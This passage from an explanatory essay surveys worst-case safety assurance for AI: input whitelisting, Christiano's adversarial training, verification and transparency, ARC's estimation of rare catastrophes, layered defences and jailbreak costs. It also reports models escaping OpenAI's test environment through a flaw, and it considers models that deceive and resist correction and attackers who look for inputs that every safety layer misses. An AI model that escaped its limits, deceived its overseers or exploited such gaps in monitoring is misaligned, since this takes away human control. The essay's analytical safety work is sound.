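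Some of these workarounds are laborious or unreliable. Verified training takes much more work than ordinary training, and adding noise works only if the developer knows roughly how much the backdoor changes an input. A cap on prompt length would have to be very low if three sentences are enough to make a model misbehave.

Restricting the inputs to a fixed list works much better. Suppose a service accepts only 10,000 listed questions, and an evaluator wants 99 percent confidence that none has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁵. If each question is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, the evaluator needs about 1.4 million failure-free responses per question, or 14 billion in all. A service that handles a billion queries a day could generate them in two weeks, but a reliable grader would also have to check them. The developer could instead store one approved answer to each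 question. Worst-case assurance is therefore possible for such a service, but its users can ask only the listed questions.

Ball and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to restrict what an AI system does. The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals, and could check the actions of other AI systems. Ball and colleagues argue that even a checker more powerful than the system it checks could miss dangerous outputs. They also ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the checker is equally capable. A possible answer is that the checker does not carry out tasks. The theorems do not settle whether the checker would work well enough on systems that people actually build.

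### Christiano's case for hope

In 2018, Christiano argued that worst-case guarantees might be achievable if researchers aimed only to prevent malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities towards a bad end. A benign failure is ordinary incompetence in an unfamiliar situation. This narrower goal avoids the well-known obstacle that no learning method can predict well in every conceivable environment, because a system that predicts badly can still refrain from working against people.

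Christiano also assumed that the overseer would be considerably smarter than the model in training and could recognise a malign failure on seeing one. He considered three methods:

- **Adversarial training.** An adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model on them. Christiano's worry was that each new failure might take much longer to find. If finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds, a year's search would find about 24, and searching a thousand times as long would find only about ten more.
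- **Verification.** A proof would cover inputs that the adversary missed, but it needs a specification. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer to specify what counts as acceptable, then verifying a faster model against it.
- **Transparency.** Researchers would look inside the model for signs of how it might fail. Christiano argued that training can make a part of the model intelligent only if the model uses that part during training. A malign failure would need this intelligence, so researchers might find the relevant machinery at work on ordinary training data.

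Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that these methods could give strong assurance. He thought that adversarial training might succeed if the adversary had enough information, but that people would struggle to know whether it had found every potential failure. He expected transparency to add safety without guaranteeing it. He thought verification would probably need orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training, and that this gap would widen in more complex environments.

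Christiano replied that how much verification adds to the cost of training depends on the property being verified. It might add little if the main task takes nearly all of the model's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model near any given model has it. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that "never acts malignly" is easy to satisfy in this sense. Shah's point about adversarial training also still holds, because assurance requires evidence that the failures are gone.

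Christiano later used "worst case" in a different sense. In *My research methodology*, he looked for training methods that would work whatever the facts about neural networks turned out to be. He rejected a method if he could tell a plausible story in which it produced a model that deliberately deceived people and resisted correction. He put the chance of finding a method that survives this test at 25 to 50 percent. He did not expect a literal proof of safety, only convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw. Those failed attempts would be a null result, and their value as evidence would depend on how good the searchers were.

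### The Alignment Research Center's programme

Christiano has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to use a model's weights to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from adversarial training with an automated catastrophe detector. This training fails when catastrophes are too rare to appear in a sample.

Understanding the model's structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but a few million are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities.

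According to ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation counts as short even if it is as long as the network itself, and it need not make sense to a person. The algorithm must not assume that inputs it has not examined resemble those it has.

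This rule can produce strange estimates. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is zero. The algorithm tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but ARC's algorithm would give about 0.0001, because nothing in its explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, that estimate would be dangerously low. The method therefore depends on finding an explanation that covers the relevant behaviour.

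The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for the sampling-free method mentioned earlier, which works on networks with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30 percent when those probabilities were a hundred times too small for sampling to estimate with similar effort. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code. The center has also launched a public contest to improve them.

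Trained networks are much harder for these algorithms, because training creates structure that they do not track. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists other missing pieces, including a way to handle realistic inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. Its author, speaking only for himself, says researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice for the estimator.

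He also explains why ARC wants to observe training. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input. Analysing finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case, much as it is with an undetectable backdoor. ARC hopes to avoid this by recording structures as they form.

In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks neural networks' behaviour very likely has good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical. He describes the programme as a backup in case other methods fail. Even if it succeeds, it would produce a well-founded estimate rather than a certificate, because its algorithms rely on assumptions, such as independence, that may be false.

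### Layers, repair and the security mindset

Some researchers think AI developers can manage without the worst-case standard. Engineers build useful systems from imperfect parts by adding independent safeguards, watching for faults and repairing them. One machine-learning researcher, replying to Shlegeris's post on worst-case thinking, expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. He was more optimistic that assumptions based on experiments would still hold as AI became more capable.

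The calculation behind layered safeguards is simple. If three layers each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets through. In general, though, the probability is:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given the first) × P(third fails, given both)

Suppose a system has three layers of defence, and one attack in 100 gets past the first. If each of those attacks has an independent 50% chance of getting past each of the other two layers, one attack in 400 gets through all three. If all three layers miss the same attacks, one in 100 still gets through, and the extra layers add nothing. An attacker who can try inputs against the whole system will look for the ones that every layer misses.

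Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, argues for a security mindset. He argues that developers who defend against each attack they can imagine will miss others, so they should look for a design whose safety follows from a short argument with few assumptions. For example, a website that hides its password file is relying on thieves not finding it. If it stores only scrambled passwords that are hard to reverse, a thief who finds the file still can't easily recover the originals.

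Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky about an AI that searches for harmful actions, but he is less worried that an AI might become capable enough during training to escape from a disconnected computer by some unknown physical means. This disagreement matters for layered safeguards because developers can repair a layer only if the first failure leaves them able to do so.

Layers are most likely to fail together when they share a weakness. Two filters may have been trained on the same examples, or two monitors may be copies of the same model. People can also be the shared weakness. Christiano expects many current methods of preventing malicious behaviour to fail together when people cannot recognise such behaviour even after someone points it out. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

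For present systems, the case for layered defenses is stronger. The hardest models to break in FAR.AI's tests had several layers, and many attackers will give up before getting past them all. Developers can also fix reported jailbreaks. But these facts don't support a low upper bound on a capable attacker's chance of success unless testers have measured how often the layers fail on the same attacks. If a single response could cause a catastrophe, a fix may also come too late.

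### Security measured by the attacker's cost

Practical cryptography also offers no guarantee that an attack will never succeed. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key on the first try, but the chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 10¹⁹ years. Cryptographers therefore claim that an attack would take too much computation to be worth attempting.

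Evaluators can make the same kind of claim about an AI system, but with much weaker support. The security of many encryption methods rests on a precise mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, that experts have tried to solve for decades. An AI system's resistance to jailbreaks rests on no comparable problem. If a tester finds a jailbreak for $278, the cost of finding one is at most $278. But if another tester spends $14,200 without finding any, there may still be a $5 attack that the tester didn't think of.

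The balance between attacker and defender may also be worse for the defender than it is in cryptography. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs and adds almost no work for the defender. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, halving the share of bad behaviour lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only about 0.07 of a sentence when β is 10. That figure could understate the attacker's extra work, since blind searches get much harder as prompts get longer. But their experiment produced working prompts with little effort, by sampling them from a model trained to behave badly.

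Cost is still a useful measure if a claim specifies the attacker's budget and the methods that testers tried.

### Limits on what the system can do

A developer can also limit the harm from a system without predicting its behaviour. For example, the refund cap in the shop's payment software holds whatever the assistant writes, so the softmax argument does not affect it.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July used a previously unknown flaw, so they could do more than the intended limits allowed. Limits also have to cover every route to harm. For example, the refund cap would not stop the assistant from revealing customers' addresses if it could read them.

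Limits can also make a claim about probability more useful. The chat assistant's worst-case claim assumes an attacker makes no more than 1,000 attempts. The service could enforce that limit on each account, but it would also have to check identities so that one person couldn't get more attempts by opening more accounts.

Limiting the number of responses from the chat assistant, however, cannot reduce the harm from one complete set of instructions. The developer could remove material about nerve agents from the training data, but a capable model might reconstruct the missing steps from general chemistry, or a user might supply them in the prompt. A model that knew little chemistry would be easier to defend but less useful to chemists.
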